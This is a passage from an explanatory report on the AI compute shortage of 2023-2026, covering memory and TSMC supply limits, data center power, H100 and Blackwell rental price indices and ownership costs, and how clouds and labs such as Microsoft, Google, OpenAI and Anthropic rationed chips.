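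The three companies started with little spare capacity. After a price collapse cost them tens of billions of dollars, they cut spending on expansion to prevent another. In Dawn's *Memory chip crunch set to drive up smartphone prices*, the consultant William Keating described their approach as "Keep capacity tight, keep prices high." AI demand then exceeded their expectations.

Memory makers can't add capacity quickly. New factories open in 2028, and the research firm Counterpoint expects DRAM capacity to grow by 50 percent from 2026 to 2028, according to Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips*. That is about 22 percent a year, while sales of AI compute have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. SK Hynix has sold all its DRAM and HBM through 2029. Buyers who used to rely on informal agreements now sign contracts for up to five years and pay 25 to 30 percent in advance.

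Global DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369 percent higher than a year earlier, although shipments had grown only about 4 percent, according to Counterpoint figures in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. These figures imply that the average price was about 4.5 times its level a year earlier. Some of the increase reflects a shift toward more expensive kinds of memory, but most buyers were paying far more for the same product.

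Many of those buyers had nothing to do with AI. Apple raised MacBook prices by $100 to $500. The price of an Xbox rose by a third to $600, and the price of Amazon's Echo Dot speaker rose by 60 percent to $80. Motorola halved the storage in its new Edge phone but charged $50 more. Makers of cheap phones had the hardest time, because memory was expected to make up 43 percent of the component cost of a phone selling for under about $200, according to a Counterpoint estimate in The Indian Express' *More expensive phones, PCs*.

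Analysts at first underestimated how far phone shipments would fall in 2026. Early that year Counterpoint expected a fall of 2.1 percent, according to Eastern Eye's *Smartphones and PCs may get up to 20 per cent more expensive*. Gartner later forecast a fall of 8.4 percent. By November, Wang (2026) reported a far larger drop in shipments of phone processors in *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%*. Each figure showed a steeper decline than the last, though the processor figure isn't directly comparable with the others because processor shipments can fall further than phone sales when manufacturers use up their stocks.

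### Leading-edge wafers

TSMC had no shortage of advanced wafers in 2023, but by October 2025 Wei was calling capacity for both wafers and packaging "very tight" (*Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2025). Capacity tightened partly because almost all AI chip designers moved to the same production process at once. Chipmakers name each generation of their technology after a length in nanometers, though the number is now little more than a label. In 2026 Nvidia's Rubin, Google's latest TPUs, Amazon's Trainium3 and AMD's MI350X all moved to TSMC's 3-nanometer process, which phone and computer makers were still using.

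Customers could not easily switch from TSMC to another manufacturer. UDN's *TrendForce：AI 競爭成供應鏈軍備賽 先進封裝、3nm 製程同步緊缺* explains that Samsung and Intel lagged behind TSMC at 3 nanometers, and that designers had chosen a manufacturer one to three years earlier. Nvidia had anticipated the shortage and reserved wafers, packaging, memory and even the glass cloth used in circuit boards. Google and others reserved less, and sometimes had one component but lacked others they needed to finish a product.

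The memory shortage helped AI companies a little, because expensive memory depressed phone sales and phone makers needed fewer 3-nanometer wafers. SemiAnalysis calculates that a quarter of the phone industry's 3-nanometer wafers would be enough for 700,000 Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million TPUv7s. The TPUs would amount to about 3.5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of all the compute that chipmakers added in 2025. The chips would also need memory and packaging.

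Otherwise TSMC had to get more output from existing plants or build new ones. It converted 5-nanometer machines to 3-nanometer work and began adding 3-nanometer plants in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. 张's *台积电法说会* reports that TSMC added another in October 2026, with production due in the first half of 2028. A new process takes far longer. Wei estimated five to seven years to develop one, build the plants and reach high volume.

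### Why suppliers expanded cautiously

TSMC could have started expanding earlier. SemiAnalysis points out that although the AI boom began in late 2022, TSMC's capital spending did not exceed its previous peak until 2025. An analyst on the company's October 2025 call said that its revenue had grown by 50 percent since 2022, but its capital spending by only about 10 percent. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, replied that revenue ought to grow faster than spending if the company was doing its job.

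TSMC's position when it had to decide helps explain its caution. In July 2023 it expected its revenue for the year to fall by about 10 percent, and AI processors brought in only about 6 percent of sales. It forecast that their share would reach the low teens in five years, and Liu warned against extrapolating from what he called a "short-term frenzy." According to an analyst's later recollection, AI's share was already in the mid-teens in 2024.

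Even a supplier that expects demand to last may have good reason not to build. Suppose a plant costs $20 billion. Over its life it earns $26 billion after running costs if demand lasts, and $8 billion if there is a slump. On average, the plant pays for itself only if the chance of lasting demand is above

(20 − 8) ÷ (26 − 8) = 67 percent

A supplier that puts the chance at 60 percent should therefore wait. Its customers might gain a great deal from the extra chips, but the supplier would bear the loss in a slump. If customers paid in advance and would forfeit $6 billion in a slump, the plant would earn $14 billion in that case and the threshold would fall to 50 percent. This is probably why memory makers now insist on prepayment and some ask customers to help pay for factories.

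Suppliers also have trouble estimating demand. If three rivals each plan to win half the market, their orders add up to one and a half times actual demand, even if all three are sincere. Wei told investors in July 2026 that he believed each customer was telling him the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth."

In January, though, when TSMC was preparing to spend $52 billion to $56 billion in a year, he had been "very nervous" and thought that investing carelessly would be a disaster, according to the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). He spent months questioning the cloud companies that buy his customers' chips and checked their finances. By July TSMC had raised its budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion. It was also checking the progress of data centers so that its chips would not end up in storage.

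### Buildings and electricity

Toward the end of 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that the company's biggest problem was power and finishing buildings near it fast enough. Without them, he said, a company could have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in," and this was Microsoft's situation at the time (Tom's Hardware, *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity*). He lacked "warm shells," buildings with power and cooling ready for servers.

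Nadella didn't say how many chips were idle, so it's impossible to say how much compute was involved. But a building that supplies 100 megawatts to its servers has room for about 48,000 Blackwells at 2,090 watts each. If each chip costs around $37,000, a delay in finishing that building would leave about $1.8 billion worth of chips idle.

Redmond Magazine's *Generation AI* (2025) suggests that Microsoft slowed its data center construction earlier that year because it lacked power. The slowdown could also have caused the lack of power, since a company that builds fewer data centers in the spring may well have nowhere to put its chips in the fall.

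Wei heard a different account from the cloud companies. When he asked about electricity, they told him that they had begun planning for it five or six years earlier, and that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck. Both accounts can be true, since one company may lack buildings while another lacks chips. But the cloud companies wanted Wei to build more capacity, which gave them a motive to tell him this. Nadella had no such motive for saying that his chips were idle, and the admission was rather embarrassing for Microsoft. His statement is good evidence of a power shortage at one very large company, but not across the industry.

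Developers can build a data center fairly quickly, but supplying it with electricity is harder. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and the record for the power capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A site that draws hundreds of megawatts needs a high-voltage connection, so the utility must check whether its lines and power plants can handle the load, then build whatever is missing. The site also needs transformers to lower the voltage, and manufacturers make the largest ones to order. A developer can avoid some of the wait by generating its own electricity with gas turbines, but it has to wait for those to be delivered too.

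In November 2026 the International Energy Agency listed grid connection delays and power equipment shortages among the limits on data center growth, alongside packaging and memory. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceeded what their grids could support, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). These plans overstate future demand because companies will not build all of them.

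### Shortages in late 2026

By July 2026, TSMC had sold out its CoWoS packaging capacity through the end of the year, and new orders faced waits into 2027, according to AI Central's *Sold Out*. Customers had also booked all of its 3-nanometer output for 2026. Packaging machines that used to arrive in three to six months were taking up to eight months.

In late August Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that customers' forecasts pointed to 100 percent growth in the following year, but that Nvidia expected about 70 percent because supply was limited. Nvidia named memory as its biggest constraint. *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026) infers a shortfall of roughly $100 billion. Analysts expected Nvidia to make about $411 billion in its current fiscal year, so the 30-point gap between the two growth rates is worth about $123 billion.

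The sum is large, but it is only about 15 percent of the $822 billion that customers' forecasts implied. Liu put the packaging gap in 2023 at 20 percent. World Journal cites analysts who put it at about 20 percent in mid-2026 and expected it to narrow to 10 percent by the end of the year. The brokerage forecast relayed by UDN has TSMC's overall gap widening to between 15 and 20 percent in 2027. These numbers measure different things, and all of them depend on what customers claim to need. If they are roughly right, suppliers have multiplied their output without much reducing the share of demand they fail to meet.

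Delivery times for complete systems varied widely. One reseller told Martin that business customers might wait 8 to 12 months. Another was getting quotes of 12 to 16 weeks from Dell and similar manufacturers, while Supermicro, which had taken the risk of stocking certain models in advance, could ship within about two weeks.

TrendForce expected TSMC to expand its CoWoS packaging capacity by more than 60 percent in 2027 and the worst of the shortage to ease slightly. In October 2026 TSMC left its capital budget unchanged and reported that CoWoS demand was still strong, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*.

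Building sites may become harder to find. On November 3, 2026, US voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure about them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites a CNBC count of 41 measures in 10 states that would restrict construction in various ways. Opponents complained of higher utility bills, water use and air pollution. The votes came too late to affect the shortages of 2024 and 2025, but they may limit where companies can install the chips from TSMC's new plants.

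## Rental prices: what the market for chips shows

In 2024 frontier labs said they could not get enough chips and TSMC's packaging lines were full, yet the rent for an H100 fell by about a third. Rents kept falling until October 2025, rose through most of 2026 and fell again in November 2026. New figures come out every hour, which makes rents the most up-to-date evidence on scarcity. Rents are also hard to interpret, because in mid-2026 an H100 could cost less than $2 or more than $12 an hour depending on the seller and the terms.

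### On-demand prices and contracts

The most flexible way to rent a chip is on demand, by the hour and without commitment. Providers seldom change their on-demand prices. When demand grows, they first rent out their idle chips, and they raise the price only once they expect the chips to stay rented even at the higher price. For short rentals, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) therefore treats the share of chips in use as a better sign of demand than the price. Spot capacity costs less because the provider can take it back at short notice. *Spotlight* (2026) found that hyperscalers' H100 prices in June 2026 averaged $10.08 an hour on demand and $2.87 for spot.

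Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lets customers reserve chips for particular dates and adjusts the price every quarter. In an example from AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, a customer in March 2025 reserves four servers for 48 hours at $31.46 per server-hour. Each server holds eight H100s, so a chip costs $3.93 an hour, and the customer pays the full $6,041 in advance.

Negotiated contracts of six months or more make up most of the rental market by value. Smaller AI companies usually sign for one to three years, while frontier labs sign for four or five, often for clusters of 50 megawatts or more, enough to power about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Providers like long contracts because they can borrow against them. SemiAnalysis considers the one-year rental price the most sensitive to a tightening market, because large buyers who run short of chips turn to one-year contracts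 and compete with everyone else for them.

Hyperscalers charge much more than neoclouds for the same chip. In September 2026 the neocloud RunPod listed H100s at $1.99 to $3.49 an hour, while Microsoft charged $6.98 and AWS $6.88, according to *AquiLLM* (2026). This gap is weak evidence about scarcity. In *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy*, Patel and Nishball (2024) attribute it to the hyperscalers' business customers, who already keep their data with them, and to the high margins hyperscalers are used to earning.

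### How the indices are built

Silicon Data (2025) launched a daily H100 rental index on Bloomberg terminals in May 2025 and described it as the world's first. Its competitor Ornn bases its prices only on completed trades and, according to BriefGlance's *Ornn AI Brings GPU Pricing to Bloomberg, Taming the Compute Market*, adjusts them for differences in hardware. Chowdhry (2026), in *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*, reports plans for futures that would let buyers and lenders hedge against changes in Ornn's spot prices.

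SemiAnalysis publishes two series of H100 rental prices. One is an hourly composite of prices from clouds and marketplaces, supplemented by surveys. The other covers one-year contracts and gives the range of the middle half of prices, based on a monthly survey of more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers. The firm also arranges some rentals itself, so it knows the market well but has a commercial interest in it.

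Listed prices can be well above what customers pay. In April 2026 B200s averaged $3.82 an hour in private trades and $5.24 on price lists, according to Compute Desk's *What does a B300 cost?*

Neoclouds and marketplaces post prices that change often and that software can collect. Hyperscalers' list prices rarely change (AWS's on-demand H100 price was the same in September 2026 as in June), and their large customers negotiate discounts in private. CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026), a draft method from July 2026, leaves out hyperscalers. It gives every listing the same weight, up to a cap of 25 percent per provider, so an offer of one server can count as much as an offer of a thousand. SemiAnalysis gives hyperscalers extra weight, which helps explain why its composite is so high. Frontier labs get much of their compute through multi-year deals, which no index covers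 well.

### The fall from 2023 to October 2025

These are H100 rents per hour from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*:

| Period | Composite index | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| First quarter of 2024 | $5.78 | $2.50–3.10 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
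| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

At the height of the 2023 rush, some customers paid more than $8 an hour to rent an H100, according to *$2 H100s*, an October 2024 essay by Cheah, who co-founded a company that rents chips to run open models. By August 2024, customers willing to bid for a few days or weeks of use could get one for $1 to $2 an hour.

The decline continued in 2025. Silicon Data's index averaged $2.36 in June, down from $3.06 some months earlier, according to AI CERTs. That month AWS cut its on-demand H100 price by 44 percent (*Announcing up to 45% price reduction for Amazon EC2 NVIDIA GPU-accelerated instances*, 2025). Rents for the newer B200 also fell, from about $3.20 early in the year to $2.80 by the fall, according to TrendForce's *Why GPU Rental Prices Keep Falling*. In October the software company Cast AI predicted another sharp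 drop, according to Techzine's *GPU prices are sky-high, but poised to collapse*. But rents on one-year contracts reached their low that month and then rose.

### How rents can fall during a shortage

H100 rental prices fell in 2024 partly because Nvidia made many more of the chips. Late in the year, customers also began planning for Blackwell, and a better chip lowers the value of the old one. Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) calculate in *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* that an H100 would have to rent for $0.98 an hour to compete with a Blackwell GB200 at $2.20, which implies that the GB200 does about 2.25 times as much work in an hour. Old chips can therefore get cheaper even while new ones are unobtainable. In the fall of 2024, Nvidia said Blackwell was sold out for the next year, while resellers were offering H100s for under $2 an hour.

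Cluster size also mattered. The chips in a training run constantly exchange results, so 20 separate clusters of 1,000 chips can't do the work of one connected cluster of 20,000. Patel and Nishball found that most neocloud clusters had 2,048 chips or fewer. Frontier labs had outgrown these and were building or contracting for far larger ones. Cheah estimated that fewer than 50 teams worldwide wanted 128 or more H100s at a time to train new models, while more than 50 clusters of that size existed. He expected big clusters to keep renting for at least $2.90 because their customers had no alternative.

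Some of the surplus came from companies that had booked too much. In 2023 startups signed contracts of three to five years at $4 or more an hour, often paying at least half up front, to get chips sooner. Then Meta and others released good open models, and many startups found it cheaper to adapt one of those than to train their own. Others had waited at least six months for their chips and no longer needed them when they arrived. A startup that has already paid $4 for an hour it can't use is better off subletting it for $2 than leaving the chip idle. Such sellers can push rents below the cost of owning a chip, at least for a while.

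By late 2024, a small company looking for a few dozen H100s faced no shortage. The low rents it paid are consistent with the labs' complaints, because the labs wanted larger clusters and newer chips. In March 2025, Patel and colleagues still called GPU rental a buyers' market, with more than 100 providers competing for mostly the same customers.

### The rise of 2026

The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, measured at the midpoint of SemiAnalysis' range. Demand for open models and coding agents took up most of the spare capacity in January and February. Rising memory prices also limited supply by making servers so expensive that some operators postponed or abandoned new clusters. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had nothing left. Some renters divided up their clusters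 and sublet the parts.

The composite index shows none of this. On-demand H100s had been sold out since February, which is a shortage in the strict sense, yet the index stood at $2.80 in March, slightly below its October level.

Providers also used contract terms to choose among customers. CoreWeave raised prices by more than 20 percent toward the end of 2025 and began requiring smaller customers to sign for three years instead of one, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* (2026). AWS raised its reservation prices by about 15 percent in January, after cutting them once in 2024 and twice in 2025, according to ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices*. By mid-2026 AWS was charging $5.19 an hour for a reserved H100, about a third more than in March 2025.

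Ornn's spot prices dipped early in the year, when contract rents were already climbing, and then rose much faster. The investor Tomasz Tunguz noted that the B200 went from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April. Silicon Data's B200 series began the year just under $5 and had reached only $5.50 to $5.80 by August, according to *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian news report. Much of the difference between the two increases therefore comes from where each index started.

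In October the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz published Ornn figures for the year so far, and press accounts of them disagree. Asianet Newsable reports that rents rose 160 percent for the H200, 120 percent for the B200 and 35 percent for the H100. Another Russian account, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), gives 143, 111 and 54 percent. Asianet Newsable uses 143 percent for how far the highest rent stood above a chip's expected value if it depreciates evenly over six years. That doesn't resolve the conflict, because if the expected value started at January's rent, it would fall during the year, and the H200's gap above it would have to exceed 160 percent. In both accounts, H200 and B200 rents more than doubled and the H100's rose much less.

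On November 17, Nvidia's Colette Kress told investors that customers were renewing Hopper rentals at up to twice the original rate and that B300 rents had risen more than 60 percent since the chip was introduced, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). Nvidia benefits when customers believe its chips hold their value, and "up to twice" describes only the largest increases.

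### What a chip costs its owner

A rent includes a scarcity premium if it exceeds what the owner needs to cover costs and earn a normal return. The cost of one rented hour is

(yearly repayment + maintenance + hosting) ÷ (8,760 × share of hours rented) + electricity

*Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026) supplies most of the inputs. It prices an eight-chip server at $285,000 and adds 18 percent for networking and storage, for a total of about $42,000 per chip. Patel and Nishball gave a similar estimate for an eight-H100 server in October 2024, $283,000 to $318,000 without storage. The owner repays the money in equal installments over five years at 9.33 percent interest, so each year's payments equal 25.9 percent of the price. The interest rate represents the return that lenders and investors require. For the B200, the table uses a 2026 quotation of $600,000 for eight chips from *DumpsterCluster*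 (2026). Including overhead, an H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts of power and a B200 about 2.3.

| Cost per hour | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment of the purchase price | $1.24 | $2.22 |
| Maintenance at 3.5 percent of the price a year | $0.17 | $0.30 |
| Hosting at $150 per kilowatt a month | $0.29 | $0.47 |
| Electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour | $0.21 | $0.35 |
| **Total if rented all the time** | **$1.91** | **$3.34** |
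| **Total if rented 70 percent of the time** | **$2.64** | **$4.62** |

A customer on a one-year contract pays for every hour, so the rent should be compared with $1.91. The midpoint of one-year H100 rents was 56 percent above $1.91 in the second half of 2023, 5 percent above it at the end of 2024 and 11 percent below it in October 2025. By April 2026 it was 26 percent above. The fall through October 2025 was mostly a loss of margin, since Epoch AI estimates that an H100's purchase price declined only from $30,000 to $26,000 between 2023 and 2025.

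These premiums depend on the rents owners expect in later years. After a one-year contract ends, the owner has to find customers for four more years, and an owner who expects rents to fall by 15 percent a year needs about $2.50 in the first year to break even. Measured against $2.50, the premium in late 2023 was only about 19 percent, and anybody who bought H100s at the end of 2024 to rent them out was probably making a mistake. Cheah advised readers at the time not to buy. He assumed that rents would halve over five years and estimated that an owner needed a rent of $2.85 to match the stock market.

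Costs also rose in 2026. Sellers were asking $40,555 per H100 in new eight-chip servers, according to Hashrate Index's *Introducing The AI Hardware Price Index*. At that price, owning an H100 costs $2.11 an hour and the April premium shrinks to 14 percent, so part of the higher rent covered more expensive servers. The cheapest rentals may have carried no premium. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) reports an H100 rental price of $1.87 an hour on the marketplace Vast.ai and a calculated ownership cost of $1.89, excluding interest and idle hours.

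The change was larger for the newest chips. Ornn's B200 rent of $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 wouldn't have covered the cost of a new chip even if the owner had rented it out every hour. Silicon Data's August rates were 19 to 26 percent above the cost of a chip that is idle 30 percent of the time.

### The dispute of late 2026

On December 4 SemiAnalysis posted that contract rents for B300s and GB300s had fallen 10 percent in November, which was the first monthly decline for many contracts. An executive at a company that runs models for customers told The Information that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30 to 40 percent in a few weeks, according to NOWNEWS. Cheah had just negotiated three- to five-year leases on Blackwells at up to 20 percent below October's average. Ornn's B200 price fell 8.8 percent between November 8 and 24, though prices recovered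 slightly afterward. At a fair for trading GPU contracts, 59 percent of attendees wanted to sell and 23 percent wanted to buy. Brokers also told The Information that startups were trying to rent out servers they had committed to, much as in 2024.

In reply to the SemiAnalysis post, Elon Musk wrote that rents were falling only for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips where network speed mattered little. He said SpaceX was seeing prices "increase significantly" for large, well-networked blocks, according to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. He also asked to rent GB300s that were already online to run Grok.

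This would be the same split as in 2024, and some of SpaceX's own behavior fits it. In late November, the company cut its rates for smaller Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to Sen. But it was also looking for a new tenant for about 50,000 H200s, because Anthropic reportedly did not intend to renew its lease. SpaceX was asking around $5 an hour, well below the $6.53 that Ornn reported for actual trades. That block is ten times Musk's threshold, so the low asking price counts against his account, although these were older chips and the tenant would have to wait until early 2027 for them. Musk gave no figures, and he has an interest in large blocks being seen as scarce, because SpaceX earns a great deal from renting them out.

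If B300 rents rose 60 percent and then fell 10 percent, they were still 44 percent above where they started. Even SpaceX's reduced Blackwell rate was at least twice the cost of owning a B200 that is rented out 70 percent of the time. Owners were still collecting a scarcity premium in early December, though a smaller one than in October.

Opinions differ on whether it will last. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the world had built far too little computing infrastructure. Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before 2008, warned that if the reports of steep declines were true, prices could fall further. Nvidia's newer Rubin chips were already shipping in volume and could lower rents for Blackwell chips, as Blackwell was once expected to do to rents for the H100. None of the public indices reports rents by cluster size, so Musk's claim is not easy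 to check.

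## Company statements and rationing inside labs and clouds

Rental indices miss most of the compute that hyperscalers and frontier labs use, because the companies own it or rent it under private contracts. Outsiders learn about this compute mainly from executives' statements on earnings calls, in interviews and in posts explaining why a product is late. Reports of delayed launches or customers turned away describe real events, and the details may show what ran short. But these reports can't show how far demand exceeds supply, because companies rarely announce that they had enough chips.

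In February 2026 Logan Kilpatrick, the product lead for Google AI Studio, wrote that the gap between compute supply and demand was probably growing by a single-digit percentage every day, according to PC Gamer's *'The compute bottleneck is massively under appreciated' says Google AI Studio lead* (2026). He can't have meant this as a measurement, because at 1 percent a day the gap would grow 38-fold in a year, and at 5 percent more than 50-million-fold.

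Executives also have reasons to talk up a shortage. Investors kept asking Microsoft whether its spending on data centers would pay off, and a strong answer was that customers wanted more than the company could supply. A shortage can also excuse slow growth and make higher prices easier to accept. But Microsoft didn't use that excuse in January 2025, when growth in its cloud business, Azure, came in at the bottom of the forecast range. The finance chief, Amy Hood, blamed the result on the company's own sales effort for non-AI services and said that AI revenue had beaten expectations.

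### When the clouds expected relief

Microsoft made many forecasts on its quarterly calls, which can be compared with what happened. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, made similar forecasts.

| Company and date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, July 2024 | More AI capacity and faster growth from January 2025 | Growth did speed up, but the shortage continued |
| Microsoft, January 2025 | Supply roughly in line with near-term demand by the end of June 2025 | Still short in July |
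| Amazon, February 2025 | Constraints start to ease in the second half of 2025 | In July, Amazon expected to need several more quarters |
| Microsoft, July 2025 | Short through December 2025 | Microsoft extended the date in October |
| Alphabet, July 2025 | Tight supply into 2026 | Still short in October 2026 |
| Microsoft, October 2025 | Short until at least the end of June 2026 | Still short in July and October 2026 |

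Forecasts of a continuing shortage proved the most accurate. "I thought we were going to catch up. We are not," Hood said in October 2025.

Microsoft did get a good deal more capacity. Azure's revenue grew 29 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2024, 40 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2025, and 48 percent in the year after that, according to UDN's *微軟財報／Azure雲端強勁成長48%* (2026). But demand grew faster than Microsoft had planned for. In July 2025 Hood told investors that the shortage would ease later than expected, even though the company had not slowed its spending. Spending had not slowed, but in January she had planned for capital spending to grow more slowly in the fiscal year starting that July than in the year before. She still expected this in July but had reversed the plan by October. Some of the shortage therefore came from Microsoft underestimating demand, and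 the October decision came too late to help by December because a new data center takes far longer than that to build.

Late deliveries made the shortage worse. In October 2024 Microsoft had less to sell than planned because capacity it was leasing from other companies was delayed. Chief executive Satya Nadella expected supply and demand to start matching up in the first half of 2025. The same thing happened on a larger scale two years later, when Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026 instead of the $50 billion it had forecast. Its head of investor relations attributed the difference to outside capacity that arrived late.

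Other cloud providers reported similar shortages. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in February 2025 that the company could have been growing faster if not for slow chip deliveries and a lack of power. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said that Google Cloud had ended 2024 with more demand than capacity. In the first half of 2025, Oracle's chief executive, Safra Catz, said that the company was turning customers away or giving them later dates, which she said had never happened before. The companies all had investors to reassure, which weakens their statements as evidence of a shortage. But they were also putting tens of billions of dollars into new capacity, which few companies would do just to support a story.

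### Who goes short when a cloud does

Hood said in January 2026 that Microsoft gives new chips first to its own products, such as the Copilot assistants in Office and GitHub, then to its researchers, and the rest to Azure's customers. She suggested that investors treat the Azure forecast as a guide to how much capacity the company had allocated to Azure.

She also said that if Azure had received all the GPUs that came online in the second half of 2025, its growth figure "would have been over 40." Azure grew 39 percent in the last quarter of that year, so the shortage held growth back by at least one percentage point. Azure's revenue in the same quarter of 2024 was roughly $17 billion, which makes a point worth about $170 million. Azure therefore gave up at least that much revenue in the quarter, and possibly much more, because she didn't say how far above 40 the figure would have been.

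Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on a podcast in the fall of 2026 that Google was forgoing cloud revenue so that Google DeepMind would have the compute it needed, and that other businesses had to plan around this. Outlook India's *Google Cloud Is "Forgoing" Revenue For AI Research, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026) reports that he did not disclose how much revenue. Google Cloud's revenue had just grown 82 percent in a year, and Pichai said it would be "incredibly difficult" to find extra capacity for customers in 2027. He said decisions made in 2024 had determined the capacity Google had in 2026.

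Both companies thus serve outside customers last, though for different reasons. These customers are short of chips partly because of how the companies choose to use the ones they own. If Google gave DeepMind fewer chips, its outside customers would have more, with no change in the total.

A cloud provider may also refuse a customer it has the capacity to serve, which may look just like a shortage to the customer. In October 2025, an analyst asked Nadella about a large deal that had gone to a rival. He replied that Microsoft turns down some demand it could serve, for example when it is too concentrated in one customer, location or type of service.

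### Delays, limits and cancelled products

On February 27, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model, but only to subscribers paying $200 a month. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company had wanted to include $20 subscribers too but was "out of GPUs" and would add tens of thousands the following week. The shortage delayed access for the $20 subscribers by about a week.

The next shortage lasted longer. In late March OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT, and users flooded it with requests for pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Altman announced temporary limits and warned that releases would be late and the service sometimes slow. *We Do Not Have Enough Compute* (Weinbach, 2025) reports that Altman also asked publicly for GPUs in blocks of 100,000. According to Weinbach, that same week Elon Musk's xAI was moving chips from training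 to inference because its Grok 3 model had become popular in India, and Google was giving more of its TPUs to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Weinbach also estimated that 100,000 Hopper GPUs could handle 250,000 to 500,000 requests at once. But he had to guess the size of OpenAI's model, used Gemini to help with the numbers, and did the calculation for text, although image requests had overloaded the system. The estimate gives a rough sense of scale, but it doesn't show how many more chips OpenAI needed.

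In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly usage limits for subscribers to its Claude models, on top of its existing five-hour limits. It expected the new limits to affect fewer than 5 percent of subscribers and explained that some people were running its coding tool, Claude Code, around the clock, while others shared or resold accounts. This is weak evidence of a shortage, because a company that charges flat fees has reason to limit its heaviest users even if it has chips to spare.

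The limits of March 2026 are better evidence of a compute shortage because they depended on the time of day. Anthropic made subscribers use up their allowance faster at peak hours and for a while doubled it at other times, according to The Decoder. It would have had little reason to vary the limits by hour if the only problem had been unprofitable users. Scientific American reports that some heavy users reached their five-hour limit in 20 minutes. A few weeks earlier, the head of Claude Code, Boris Cherny, had said that a default setting for how the model thinks was now lower. Customers are less likely to notice a change like that than a usage limit, so public complaints probably understate how much rationing goes on.

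Claude also had frequent outages that spring. Its API was available 98.95 percent of the time in the 90 days to April 8, which means about 23 hours of downtime. Established cloud providers usually manage 99.99 percent, or about 13 minutes of downtime over the same period. David Hsu, the founder of the software company Retool, preferred Anthropic's model but moved to OpenAI because of the outages. The uptime figure doesn't separate outages caused by a lack of chips from those caused by software faults, but a lack of chips is a plausible cause because Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion in April. Lennart Heim told Scientific American that unused data centers are ruinously expensive, so a lab like Anthropic wants to build exactly as much as it needs but can't forecast how much that will be.

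In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would close its video generator, Sora, partly to free compute for coding and business products. The closure shows that OpenAI valued those products more than Sora, though it might have closed Sora even with more chips. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told The Wall Street Journal that she spent much of her time looking for capacity that would be available soon, and that the company was shelving projects for lack of it.

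Some companies soon began charging for heavy use instead of capping it. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, introduced new limits for its Copilot coding assistant in April 2026, and users who reached them had to wait or switch to another model. In June it began charging by usage. In July Microsoft reported that Copilot consumption was higher than expected and that profit margins had improved, so at least some programmers had been willing to pay for more than the old plans gave them.

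Even Meta, which owns one of the world's largest fleets of AI chips, could not buy all the Gemini capacity it wanted. Google turned down part of its request in March 2026, according to AI Central. Meta used Gemini to moderate content and detect scams because it did both better than Meta's own Llama models. The refusal disrupted several projects, and Meta told employees to use fewer tokens. It later moved the moderation work to a newer model of its own, Muse Spark. Meta lacked access to a competitor's model, and Google may have had commercial reasons to put a rival last. But Google was clearly short of chips itself, because it was paying SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, or about $11.50 per GPU-hour, to serve Gemini's business customers.

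### How a lab divides its chips

When usage of a lab's products jumps, the lab is likely to take chips from experiments first. Experiments are easier to postpone because each is small and no customer is waiting for it. Taking chips from products would make responses slow or fail, which drives customers away. Pausing a training run would delay the model that the lab's next products depend on.

A hypothetical lab has 100 units of compute. It uses 25 for a training run, gives its users whatever they need, and leaves the rest to its researchers. If usage rises by 20 percent, the extra compute comes out of the researchers' share, and the cut can be large.

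| | Day, before | Night, before | Day, after | Night, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving users | 60 | 35 | 72 | 42 |
| Training run | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
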